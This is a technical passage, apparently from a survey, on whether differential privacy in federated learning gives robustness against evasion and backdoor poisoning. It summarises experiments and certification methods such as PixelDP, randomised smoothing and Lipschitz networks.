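A model can also be robust without being private. Suppose a hospital's classifier scores each patient by x₁ − x₂, where both values lie between −5 and 5, and every score is on the correct side of zero by at least 2. With r = 0.2, an attacker can shift a score by at most 0.4, so no attack succeeds. Now suppose the training procedure stores one patient's diagnosis code, 417, in the last digits of the first weight, making it 1.00000417. This changes each score by at most about 0.00002, so the classifier is still robust, but anyone who reads the weight learns the code. If the weight always ends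 in those digits when the patient's record is included and never does when it is missing, differential privacy requires 1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ, which holds only if δ is at least 1.

Differential privacy doesn't hide the model from a white-box attacker. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that private training limits how much the released parameters can reveal about any one training record. FGSM and PGD use those parameters to compute a gradient, which may reveal almost nothing about any one person's data and still show the attacker how to change the predicted label.

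### Could privacy help indirectly?

A better argument is that an attacker who trains a surrogate on a few clients' data would benefit from other clients' data, some of which a model trained without differential privacy may leak. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro measured such leaks in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (NDSS 2022). One of their attacks was membership inference, in which a client tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

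| Data | No privacy | Clients add noise (ε = 8.6) | Server adds noise (ε = 5.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Purchase100 (shopping records) | 68% | 54% | 55% |

Privacy thus made it much harder to learn about particular records. But an attacker can train a surrogate on data that only resembles the target's training data, and differential privacy allows a model to learn what many records have in common. Naseri and colleagues also tried property inference, which infers general characteristics of a client's data. Noise added by the clients did not prevent the attack. When the server added the noise, the attack's accuracy fell only from 87% to 85% at ε = 8.1, and at ε = 4.7 the model became too inaccurate to be useful.

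Clients who attack with their own data still have that data under differential privacy. Li, Gao and Wang found that surrogates work better when the target has trained on the same images, and privacy does limit this advantage over outsiders. Suppose a client prepares an altered input from its own data, without seeing the global model. Under user-level DP, the client's participation can raise the probability that this input fools the model to at most e^ε times its value without the client, plus δ. With ε = 1, an input that would fool the model 30% of the time without the client's participation could fool it up to 82% of the time with it. The limit is loose even for one client, and it does not reduce the original 30%.

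Differential privacy also limits overfitting, because a model can't memorise a record that has little influence on it. This helps the model do about as well on new data as on its training data, provided the new data are ordinary inputs from the same source. An attacker chooses unusual inputs, and image networks that classify new photographs accurately often have zero accuracy under attack.

The argument is more relevant to adversarial training, because networks can also overfit to the adversarial examples they train on, as Hayes, Balle and Kumar (2022) note in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private*. Privacy might then narrow the gap between robust accuracy on the training data and on new data, but both accuracies could still be low.

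Even the effect on overfitting is less certain when a federation uses aggregation rules designed to resist malicious clients. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) derives a lower bound on how far apart models trained on two neighbouring datasets can end up, and this bound grows with the amount of privacy noise.

Protecting training data may even conflict with robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) found that the defences that best prevented attackers from reconstructing training data from a model also tended to leave models more vulnerable to adversarial examples. These defences were not forms of differential privacy, so the result only suggests that differential privacy might have the same effect. *Understanding the Interplay between Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning*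 (2021) found that stronger privacy noise on the clients' side could raise or lower robustness.

### Poisoning by a few participants

Differential privacy directly protects against poisoning, because a poisoning attacker changes the training data. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) presents theorems for converting robust algorithms into private ones, and others showing that private algorithms are robust. Robustness here means tolerating corrupted entries in the dataset, so the theorems don't apply to altered test inputs.

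The protection weakens when attackers collude. Adding or removing the data of k clients takes k steps between neighbouring datasets, and each step contributes another factor of e^ε. For datasets d and d′ that differ in this way,

Pr[M(d) ∈ A] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(d′) ∈ A] + δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

This property is called group privacy. With ε = 1, the main factor is e, or about 2.7, for one client and e^10, or about 22,000, for ten. For ten clients, the δ term also becomes about 12,800 times larger, so a δ of 10⁻⁵ grows to 0.13.

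For example, suppose that without attackers, training has a 0.1% chance of producing a model that labels a certain green car as a bird. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, the chance can rise to at most 0.27% with one malicious client, 2% with three, and 15% with five. With seven, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

The guarantee also depends on whether it protects single records or whole users. Under record-level DP, a client who poisons 100 records counts as a group of 100, but under user-level DP the same client counts as one.

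Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues cite research in which attackers got past privacy-based defences using edge-case backdoors, a form of poisoning that targets inputs that rarely occur in ordinary data. The research they cite also shows that if a model has adversarial examples, edge-case backdoors exist for it too. They suggest that researchers may need to develop defences against poisoning and evasion together.

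### Testing privacy against backdoors

Naseri and colleagues compared two ways of adding the noise. In local DP, each client trains with DP-SGD, which protects single records, before sending its update. Central DP is the user-level method described earlier, in which the server clips the updates and adds the noise.

Their main test used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, divided among 2,400 clients with 100 images each. The server chose 1% of the clients in each of 300 rounds, always including one attacker. The attacker turned the bottom-right pixel of its images white and labelled them all as zero, so that the global model would learn to classify any image with that white pixel as zero. The researchers also tested two simpler defences: clipping the updates without adding noise, and clipping them but adding too little noise to give useful privacy.

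| Defence | Backdoor success | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% |
| Clipping to length 5 | 37% | about 90% |
| Clipping to length 3 | 7% | about 90% |
| Clipping to length 5, a little noise | 16% | about 90% |
| Local DP, ε = 7.5 | 47% | 82% |
| Local DP, ε = 3 | 10% | 62% or 69% (the paper gives both) |
| Central DP, ε = 8 | 38% | 83% |
| Central DP, ε = 3 | 6% | 78% |

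Naseri and colleagues conclude that both forms of differential privacy defend better than the earlier methods, with a limited loss of accuracy. On EMNIST, this conclusion holds only in comparison with the looser clipping limit. The tighter limit, length 3, worked almost as well as central DP and reduced accuracy far less, which suggests that the privacy noise contributed little there. The evidence for differential privacy is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the attacker tried to make the model label red cars as cats. Clipping alone reduced the backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26%, while central DP at ε = 2.8 reduced it to 8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs from 84% to 78%.

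The ε values also do not measure how well the model was protected in this test. The privacy calculation assumes that the server selects clients at random, but the experiment put an attacker in every round. The formal guarantee for one client therefore does not cover this attack, and the low success rates are only experimental results.

In another test, 100 clients shared the EMNIST data and all took part in every round. With ten attackers, central DP at ε = 3 reduced the backdoor's success from 67% to 20%. Group privacy for ten clients would allow a factor of e^30, or about ten trillion, so the theorem guarantees nothing here. Clipping and noise evidently worked much better against this attack than the theorem can guarantee against every possible attack.

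Local DP has a practical weakness because a malicious client can leave out the noise. When only the honest clients added noise, the attack was more successful than with no defence.

Li, Wang and colleagues found that the noise can also hide an attack. They tested six defences that try to detect or filter out malicious updates. When attackers left out the noise, their backdoors were strong, but several of the defences could detect them. Adding the noise weakened the backdoors but made the attackers' updates look much like everyone else's. The researchers then designed an attack, called RING, in which colluding clients imitate the noise without weakening the backdoor. On four image and text datasets, with data divided unevenly among clients, RING succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against the six defences. Every countermeasure the researchers tried reduced the model's accuracy or its privacy.

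This result is compatible with group privacy. In these experiments, each honest client added noise to protect its own records, but nothing forced the malicious clients to limit their influence in the same way. About a fifth of the clients in each round were malicious, and ε was 5 or 20 in the main tests, so even a guarantee that covered every client would have been very weak. RING is a reason not to rely on noise that clients add themselves, but it doesn't test user-level DP enforced by the server, which clips every update, including the malicious ones.

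### What Gboard's privacy budget promises

In 2024, all of Gboard's neural models for next-word prediction had a formal privacy guarantee. Xu and Zhang (2024) write in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that the guarantee is meant to prevent models from memorising information unique to one user. They call ε = 10 reasonable and ε = 1 strong, provided δ is small. A Portuguese model for Brazil reached ε = 0.994 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, partly because the population was large. More than 12,000 devices contributed to each round, and each device took part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that by July 2025, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data used federated learning with differential privacy.

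Google's newest figures are in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a related measure that gives privacy loss as one number, ρ. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. Daly and colleagues report ρ = 0.215 for a new English model, compared with 0.641 for the production model. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did about as well as the production model on typing speed and how often people changed its suggestions.

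A standard formula converts ρ into an upper bound on ε for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives an ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the production model. More precise methods give somewhat lower values. For an earlier English model with ρ = 0.29, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) reports ε = 4.84, while the formula gives about 5.5.

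The new system needs less noise because it collects the data before training starts and can then space out each device's contributions. In one comparison over 5,000 rounds, each device contributed at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the older system, a device could contribute up to eight times, as little as 561 rounds apart. The new system could therefore reach ρ = 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the older one would have needed 9.54. Because the same privacy guarantee can require such different amounts of noise, neither ρ nor ε would be a good measure of robustness, even if noise did affect robustness.

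At ε = 4.7, Google guarantees that including one device's data makes any given outcome of training at most about 110 times as likely (e^ε), apart from the tiny allowance δ. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet counts as two devices, so the factor for that person is over 10,000. The guarantee covers what the model might reveal about text that people have already typed, and it doesn't limit how the keyboard's suggestions may change when someone alters a few characters. If a company trained a spam filter with the same budget, the guarantee would protect the people whose messages were used for training, but it wouldn't protect the filter's users from a spammer who rewords a message.

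### The cost of demanding both

Differential privacy and robustness to evasion don't guarantee each other, so a developer who wants both has to design for both. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust and Private Learning of Halfspaces* that achieving both can take much more data than achieving either alone. A halfspace is a linear classifier that predicts the sign of a weighted sum of d inputs. They assume that some halfspace classifies every example correctly even after a change of Euclidean length γ, called the margin. The learner must find a classifier that is still correct on nearly all inputs after changes of up to r = 0.9γ.

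The table shows how the number of training examples grows when d is at least 1/γ² and ε is constant. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Pure DP means δ = 0, and approximate DP allows a small positive δ.

| Requirement | Examples needed | d = 784, γ = 0.1 | d = 150,528, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness only | 1/γ² | 100 | 100 |
| Privacy only | 1/γ² | 100 | 100 |
| Both, approximate DP | √d/γ | 280 | 3,880 |
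| Both, pure DP | d | 784 | 150,528 |

The two values of d are the number of pixels in an MNIST digit and the number of values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The examples show how the requirements grow, but they are not estimates for real training because of the missing factors.

The proof for pure DP uses group privacy. Ghazi and colleagues construct K different learning tasks, where K grows exponentially with d. Task i has a unit vector wᵢ and two possible inputs, 1.01γwᵢ with a positive label and −1.01γwᵢ with a negative one. The vectors are almost at right angles, so the positive input of one task is only about 1.44γ from the negative input of another. An attacker who can move each input by 0.9γ can bring these two to the same point. No classifier can give that point both labels, so a classifier that is robust for one task fails on all the others.

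Now suppose a private learner solves each task with probability at least 1/2, using n examples. Someone can turn the data for one task into the data for any other by removing n records and adding n. By group privacy, a learner given the first task's data must therefore still produce a solution to each of the other tasks with probability at least ½e^(−2nε). A classifier can solve only one task, so these probabilities can't add up to more than 1:

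K · ½e^(−2nε) ≤ 1, and so n ≥ ln(K/2)/(2ε).

Because K is exponential in d, n must grow in proportion to d/ε. This argument fails without the robustness requirement. A halfspace with random weights classifies both inputs of any given task correctly half the time, so one classifier can solve many tasks at once.

For approximate DP, the lower bound of √d/γ applies only to learners that must output a halfspace. Ghazi and colleagues left open whether a learner that may output other kinds of classifier could need fewer examples. They also gave algorithms that achieve both properties with about the number of examples in the table, so achieving both is possible but takes a lot of data.

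*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from constant factors. Robustness alone therefore doesn't make the sample requirement grow in this theory. Weakening the privacy guarantee can reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) gives a robust halfspace learner under a form of privacy that protects individual attributes of a record instead of the whole record, and the learner's sample requirement doesn't depend on d.

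Noise in a model's weights gives some intuition for why the number of input features affects how stable its predictions are. *Neural Collapse Meets Differential Privacy* (2024) analyses a linear classifier in an idealised case where only one of p features carries information and the others are zero. Private training adds noise to all p weights, but on an unaltered input only the noise in the informative weight affects the score. An attacker who can change every feature by r can exploit the noise in all the weights by choosing the sign of each change so that their effects on the score add up.

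Suppose 100 training examples give a score of 50, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and r = 0.1. Without the noise, the attacker can lower the score by only 5. The average size of the noise in each weight is about 0.8, so with 1,000 features the noise lets the attacker lower the score by about 80 more, which is enough to change the prediction. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) also uses a bound on the loss under attack to suggest that privacy noise can make small neural networks less robust.

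Hayes and colleagues studied how the two requirements affect training instead of the number of examples. They derived upper bounds on the loss of a logistic regression model after t steps of gradient descent, with step size η and privacy noise σ. The main part of the bound is roughly proportional to

(1/t)[(log t/(γ − r))² + (1 + r)² + dσ²].

Ordinary training corresponds to r = 0 and σ = 0. Adversarial training reduces the effective margin from γ to γ − r, which makes the first term four times as large when γ = 0.2 and r = 0.1. Privacy adds dσ² inside the bracket. It also adds a separate term, ηdσ², which doesn't shrink with longer training.

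Hayes and colleagues write that the privacy term compounds the difficulty of learning a robust model, but in their bounds the effects of privacy and robustness mostly add up, and they don't claim that the bounds are tight. Their experiment with a small network on MNIST gives some evidence of an interaction. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.0% with ordinary training and 99.2% with adversarial training, so adversarial training alone did not reduce accuracy. Private training at ε = 3.8 reached 96.1%, and adding adversarial training lowered accuracy to 94.4%.

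## Differential privacy applied to the input at prediction time

Differentially private training limits the effect of changes to the training data, so it does not limit how much a prediction can move when the input changes. But the definition of differential privacy applies to any randomised procedure and any choice of which inputs count as neighbours. A designer can therefore make the predictor itself differentially private by treating an image as the database and its pixels as the records. This limits how much a small change to the image can affect the prediction, which is what a defence against evasion needs.

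### Pixels as records

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, built the first defence of this kind and called it PixelDP. Two inputs x and x′ are neighbours if an attacker could turn one into the other, meaning that they differ by at most the perturbation limit r. In this section r is a Euclidean length unless stated otherwise, and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The predictor works as follows:

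1. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. It runs the network on the noisy image and gets a score between 0 and 1 for each label.
3. It repeats both steps with fresh noise and averages the scores.
4. It returns the label with the highest average score.

The designer can also add the noise after an early layer, because any computation on a differentially private result keeps the guarantee. The designer must then know how much the layers before the noise can amplify a change in the input. If they can double its length, the noise must be twice as large. Training must also keep this amplification fixed, because the network could otherwise learn to scale up its early layers until the noise no longer mattered.

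For ImageNet, Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small separate network that cleans up images, placed that network in front of Google's pretrained Inception model, and fine-tuned Inception on its output. A federation that starts from a public pretrained model could add a similar network in front without redesigning the model.

### Deriving the certificate

Let sₖ(x) be the expected score of label k, averaged over the noise. A score between 0 and 1 has an expected value equal to the integral, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Differential privacy bounds each of those probabilities, so it also bounds the integral:

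sₖ(x) ≤ e^ε · sₖ(x′) + δ.

The same inequality holds with x and x′ swapped. Let a be the top label for x and b the runner-up. The certificate follows in three steps:

1. For the top label, rearranging the inequality gives a lower bound after the attack: sₐ(x′) ≥ (sₐ(x) − δ)/e^ε.
2. For the runner-up, the swapped inequality gives an upper bound: s_b(x′) ≤ e^ε · s_b(x) + δ.
3. The label cannot change if the lower bound exceeds the upper one. Multiplying through by e^ε and collecting the δ terms turns this condition into

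sₐ(x) > e^(2ε) · s_b(x) + (1 + e^ε)δ.

If the condition is met, no change of size r or less can alter the prediction. This certificate applies whatever method the attacker uses, even if they know every parameter of the model. For a federation, this is a considerable advantage over relying on secrecy, because the server may have sent the model to the attacker.

Suppose the top two expected scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and δ = 0.05. At ε = 0.5, the right side is 0.272 + 0.132 = 0.404, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 1, the right side is 0.739 + 0.186 = 0.925, so the prediction is not certified. The bounds now overlap, because the top score might fall as low as 0.313 and the runner-up might rise as high as 0.322, but this doesn't prove that an attack exists.

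A δ of 0.05 would be far too large for training data, but here δ is only an amount by which an expected score might move, and the condition already accounts for it.

A predictor can't calculate a neural network's expected scores exactly, so it estimates them from repeated runs. It then uses a statistical lower bound for the top score and an upper bound for the runner-up. Estimating the scores introduces a small chance of a false certificate, which more runs can reduce.

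The standard formula for Gaussian noise links ε to the size of the attack:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · r/ε, for ε up to 1.

With σ fixed, doubling r doubles ε. In the example, the condition holds until ε reaches about 0.98, so with σ = 0.5 the largest certified change is r ≈ 0.19. Choosing a better δ raises that limit only to about 0.195.

### A tighter radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analysed the same kind of predictor without differential privacy. Their version, randomised smoothing, counts votes instead of averaging scores: the base classifier labels many noisy copies of the input, and the most common label wins. If the top label gets a share pₐ of the votes and the runner-up gets p_b, no change shorter than

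R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pₐ) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

can alter the winner. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so σ = 0.5 gives R ≈ 0.64, more than three times the PixelDP radius.

The proof looks for the base classifier that an attacker would most like to face. Among all classifiers that give the top label a share p of the votes at x, the most vulnerable one has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of length r, it still gives that label a share of

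Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With only two labels, the top one keeps winning while this share stays above one half, which means while r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

At r = 0.19, where PixelDP can no longer certify predictions, this formula guarantees that the top label keeps at least 81% of the votes, while the PixelDP bounds guarantee only 32%. Much of the difference arises because the standard noise formula is conservative. It gives δ = 0.05 at this r and ε, while an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives δ ≈ 0.001. PixelDP also uses only two numbers, ε and δ, to summarise how much the noise distributions around x and x′ overlap, while Cohen and colleagues use the whole distributions.

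*Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018) improved on PixelDP's radius. Cohen and colleagues later proved that their own radius cannot be increased without more information about the classifier, because for any larger change to the input, some base classifier with the same votes would switch its answer. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes this worst-case analysis as the best-performing way to obtain a smoothing certificate.

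The linear classifier from earlier sections, with weights (2, −1) and bias −0.5, gives the input (1, 1) a score of 0.5, so the input's distance from the decision boundary is 0.5/√5, or about 0.224. With σ = 0.5, about 67.3% of noisy copies keep the original label, and the certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(0.673), is also about 0.224. Smoothing leaves a linear classifier's predictions unchanged and certifies the exact distance to the boundary.

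### What later privacy accounting added

Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their proof no longer used differential privacy. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, showed that a better privacy definition gives exactly the same radius. They used f-differential privacy, which replaces (ε, δ) with a curve. Imagine an observer who sees the noisy result and tries to tell whether the input was x or x′. For each false-alarm rate α, the curve gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections. For Gaussian noise it is

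G(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

At α = 0.1 and r = 0.19, the curve gives 0.81, the same worst-case vote share as before. PixelDP's radius was therefore smaller because its accounting was loose. Similarly, Abadi and colleagues obtained a smaller ε for the same training run by using a better accounting method.

The privacy version is useful because differential privacy has rules for combining several steps, even when later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If step i adds noise with standard deviation σᵢ, the whole predictor has the same certified radius as a single step with

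σ = 1/√(Σᵢ 1/σᵢ²).

Two steps with σ ≈ 0.71 each are thus equivalent to one with σ = 0.5. Lyu and colleagues used the first step to find the parts of a noisy image that matter and hide the rest. The second step could then use less noise because fewer pixels were exposed. On a test based on CIFAR-10 that they designed to reward such adaptation, accuracy on ordinary images rose by up to 15 percentage points. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate for the stated r. The masking helps only against attackers who are limited in how much they can change each pixel.

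*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies similar accounting to an image generator that removes noise over many steps. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) extends the accounting to procedures that add noise both in training and at prediction time, and includes guarantees for either stage alone as special cases. This suits backdoor attacks, which can involve both stages.

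### The price of a certificate

Noise makes images harder to classify. Lecuyer and colleagues' model correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered ImageNet photographs without PixelDP, 68.3% with PixelDP designed for r = 0.1, 57.7% for r = 0.3 and 37.7% for r = 1. On MNIST, the version for r = 1 had an accuracy of 11%, about the same as guessing.

The base classifier also has to be trained with noise. Lecuyer and colleagues obtained almost no certified accuracy when they left the noise out of training, so a federation can't expect useful certificates from adding noise only at prediction time. Training with noise takes little extra time, and on CIFAR-10 it lengthened each step from 0.65 to 0.66 seconds.

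Prediction takes more computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs of the network and 110 seconds on a graphics card to certify one ImageNet photograph. The number of runs also limits the certified radius, because even a unanimous vote leaves some uncertainty about the true vote share. With σ = 0.5 and at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, 100 unanimous votes give a certified radius of about 0.75, 1,000 give 1.23, and 100,000 give 1.9.

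If the developer measures certified accuracy on a test set beforehand, the phone can skip certifying each prediction and vote over far fewer copies. Lecuyer and colleagues found that 25 runs were usually enough to identify the top label, which took three times the computation of an ordinary prediction. A certificate typically needed 300 runs, which took 42 times the computation. With fewer runs, the user gets a prediction from a model with known certified accuracy, but does not learn whether that particular prediction has a certificate.

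With few runs, the vote may also be too close for the predictor to choose an answer, so it abstains. Cohen and colleagues' predictor abstained on 12% of ImageNet photographs with 100 runs and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a change just inside the certified radius that makes the vote nearly even, causing the predictor to abstain rather than give a wrong answer. Frequent abstentions could themselves be harmful in a fraud detector or a face check.

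Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) tried to make certificates practical on small devices, which can't run many noisy copies of an input in parallel, in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. Their method runs the network once, uses a linear approximation to estimate how noise would affect its scores, and draws samples from that estimate. On a Raspberry Pi 4 and an Nvidia Jetson board, it was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing. They also report higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without training on noisy images.

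The linear approximation calls for caution because Lin and colleagues justify it for small noise, but smoothing uses large noise. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical Euclidean length of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the example. Even a single FGSM step can leave the region where a network is linear. The method's confidence bound covers the error from drawing a limited number of samples, but not the error from replacing the network with an approximation.

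Certified radii are also small compared with the attacks in earlier sections. On CIFAR-10, a change within the limit of 8/255 per value can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, and with σ = 0.5, certifying that length would need more than 99.97% of the votes. A Euclidean radius R protects against changes of at most R/√d to all d values. For R = 0.64, this is about 3/255 on CIFAR-10 and less than half of 1/255 on a 224 by 224 colour photograph. Lyu and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing can't avoid the factor √d for a large family of noise distributions.

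Real attacks may do less damage than the certificate allows. On ImageNet, an attack of length 0.5 reduced an undefended model to 11% accuracy, while the PixelDP model designed for r = 0.1 stayed above 60%. PixelDP did worse against attacks that limit the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 69% at a limit of 0.01 and zero at 0.06, where the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues still scored 22%.

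PixelDP does not protect the privacy of the people whose data trained the model, because its training procedure is not differentially private. Lecuyer and colleagues add that even the averaged prediction is not differentially private with respect to the input. Each noisy run is differentially private, but the guarantee weakens with each additional run. The robustness certificate still holds after averaging because it requires only that the expected scores be stable.

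### Smoothing a federated model

In *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues, 2021), clients generated adversarial examples against smoothed versions of their local models and trained on noisy copies of those examples. The server combined the updates as in FedAvg. The researchers simulated 1,000 devices with 500 CIFAR-10 images each and trained AlexNet, an older image network, for 150 rounds, selecting 10% of the devices in each round.

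The federated model's certified accuracy was slightly below that of a centrally trained one. Ordinary training and adversarial training without smoothing both gave poor certified accuracy. Splitting the data unevenly across devices made no noticeable difference, which is surprising because it greatly weakened the adversarially trained models of Xiong and colleagues. However, the simulation was a fairly easy test. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so each image must have appeared on ten devices on average, and in the uneven setting half of each device's images still came from outside its main class.

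In *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) divided the data without overlap and compared FedAvg with clients training alone. They also certified against rotations and shifts of the image, which need a different kind of noise. For rotation, the predictor turns the image by random angles. If it draws the angles uniformly between −10 and 10 degrees, and the top two labels get 90% and 10% of the votes, the certificate covers any rotation of less than 8 degrees.

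Local training could match FedAvg with four clients, but with 10 or 20, each client had less data and FedAvg improved certified robustness to rotation by over 20%. The data were split randomly and evenly, which favoured local training because each client's data resembled the others'. FedAvg may therefore help more when clients' data differ. Certification took a lot of computation, because Alfarra and colleagues ran the network about 100,000 times on each of 500 images per client, or about a billion times for 20 clients.

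They also tested a setup that could suit a federation in which only some members want certificates. Ten clients trained a global model without noise, and each then fine-tuned it with noise on its own data. The fine-tuning greatly improved certified robustness. For small amounts of noise, it also gave better results than training with noise on local data from the start, and took much less computation.

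Certified robustness fell when Alfarra and colleagues let personalised local models move further from the global one. Personalisation could make attacks harder to transfer between clients because their models differ, but that difference doesn't improve a certificate, which depends on how stable the client's own model is. The certificate gets weaker if the client has too little data to train the model well.

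In research on federated learning, "certified robustness" often refers to threats other than evasion. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) uses the term for predictions that stay the same when malicious clients alter their training data. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) studies systems that combine predictions from several clients' models, and certifies some of them against clients that send corrupted outputs. Neither guarantee covers an altered input to an uncorrupted model.

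### Certificates without noise

The strongest recent results for small changes to the input come from networks that need no noise at prediction time. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes a network whose output never changes by more than its input does. This property comes mainly from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without stretching them. If the gap between the top two scores is large enough, a small change to the input cannot close it. One run gives both the prediction and an exact certificate, with no sampling error.

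The largest LipNeXt model, trained with additional synthetic images, had 92.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at r = 36/255 (about 0.14) and 55.8% at r = 108/255 (about 0.42). If an attack changes every value by the same amount, the larger radius guarantees protection only up to about 2/255 per value, a quarter of the limit used in many of the earlier attacks.

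The next table compares the methods on ImageNet.

| Method | r | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 0.09 | 59% | 68.3% |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| Randomised smoothing (2019) | 3.0 | 12% | 44% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
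| LipNeXt (2026) | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

The smoothed model from 2019 still has a clear lead over LipNeXt at r = 1, a change large enough to alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness levels out of 255. However, Cohen and colleagues tested it on only 500 photographs and needed 100,000 runs for each. LipNeXt needs one run, but its ImageNet model has two billion parameters, which would take about 4 GB at 16 bits each. A 64-million-parameter version for CIFAR-10 would fit on a phone much more easily, and it reached 71.2% certified accuracy at r = 0.14 without synthetic images.

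Hu and colleagues trained their models centrally. Federated averaging would cause a difficulty because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging a matrix that leaves its input unchanged with one that rotates it by 90 degrees gives a matrix that shrinks every input to about 71% of its length. Averaging can't make these layers enlarge a change in their input, so the bound would still hold, but repeated shrinking could bring the scores closer together and reduce the certified radii. The server could replace each average with the nearest orthogonal matrix, an operation that Hu and colleagues already perform once per epoch to remove rounding errors. It is an open question whether the resulting model would still be accurate.

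### Would noise for users' privacy earn a certificate?

Someone who sends data to a prediction service might add noise to it first, so that the service never sees the original. This is a form of local differential privacy at prediction time. In principle the same noise can also defend against evasion attacks, because PixelDP uses Gaussian noise on the input for that purpose. Whether it gives a useful robustness certificate depends on who adds the noise, how much they add, and how many noisy copies the service receives.

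This defense works only if the noise is added after the attacker changes the input and the attacker can't control the noise. Both conditions hold when a spammer writes a message and the recipient's phone adds noise before classifying it. But an attacker who is also the user, as in a face check on their own phone, can leave out the noise, just as a malicious client can in local DP training.

A smoothing certificate needs many noisy copies of the same input, but a service that receives k copies can average them and reduce the noise to σ/√k. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the remaining noise would be about 0.0016, less than half a brightness level, and the service could recover the image almost perfectly. If the user's phone did the voting and sent only the result, the service would never receive the image, so the noise wouldn't be needed to hide it.

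A single noisy copy gives a weaker guarantee. With σ = 0.5, a model that is right for 90% of noise draws without an attack is right for at least 81% after the attacker changes the input by r = 0.19, and for at least half after a change of 0.64. This limits the attacker's average success, but any one prediction may be wrong by chance. If the service smoothed again around the noisy copy, the second round of noise would provide the certificate.

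The amount of noise is a more serious obstacle. Local privacy normally has to hide which of all possible images the user sent, whereas PixelDP has to hide only the difference between an image and slightly altered versions of it. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between two CIFAR-10 images can be up to √3072, or about 55. By the standard formula, hiding such a difference at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ takes noise with a standard deviation of about 270. No classifier could recognise an image under that much noise, so there would be no confident prediction to certify. Local privacy works for collecting statistics because errors cancel out over many people, but a prediction has to be right for one person.

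Randomising the output instead of the input cannot produce a certificate under the PixelDP condition. Suppose a service with two labels releases the model's answer with probability p and the other label otherwise. This satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 and e^ε = p/(1 − p). The condition requires p/(1 − p) to exceed e^(2ε), which is impossible for any positive ε. Output randomisation fails because an attacker who flips the model's answer also flips the more likely output.

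Some systems add noise to the intermediate results that a phone computes and sends to a server. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Shredder, which learns noise that hides information about the input while preserving accuracy. For a robustness certificate, the designer would also have to bound how much the layers on the phone can amplify a change to the input. Lecuyer and colleagues note that attackers have broken earlier defences whose noise was not matched to this amplification.

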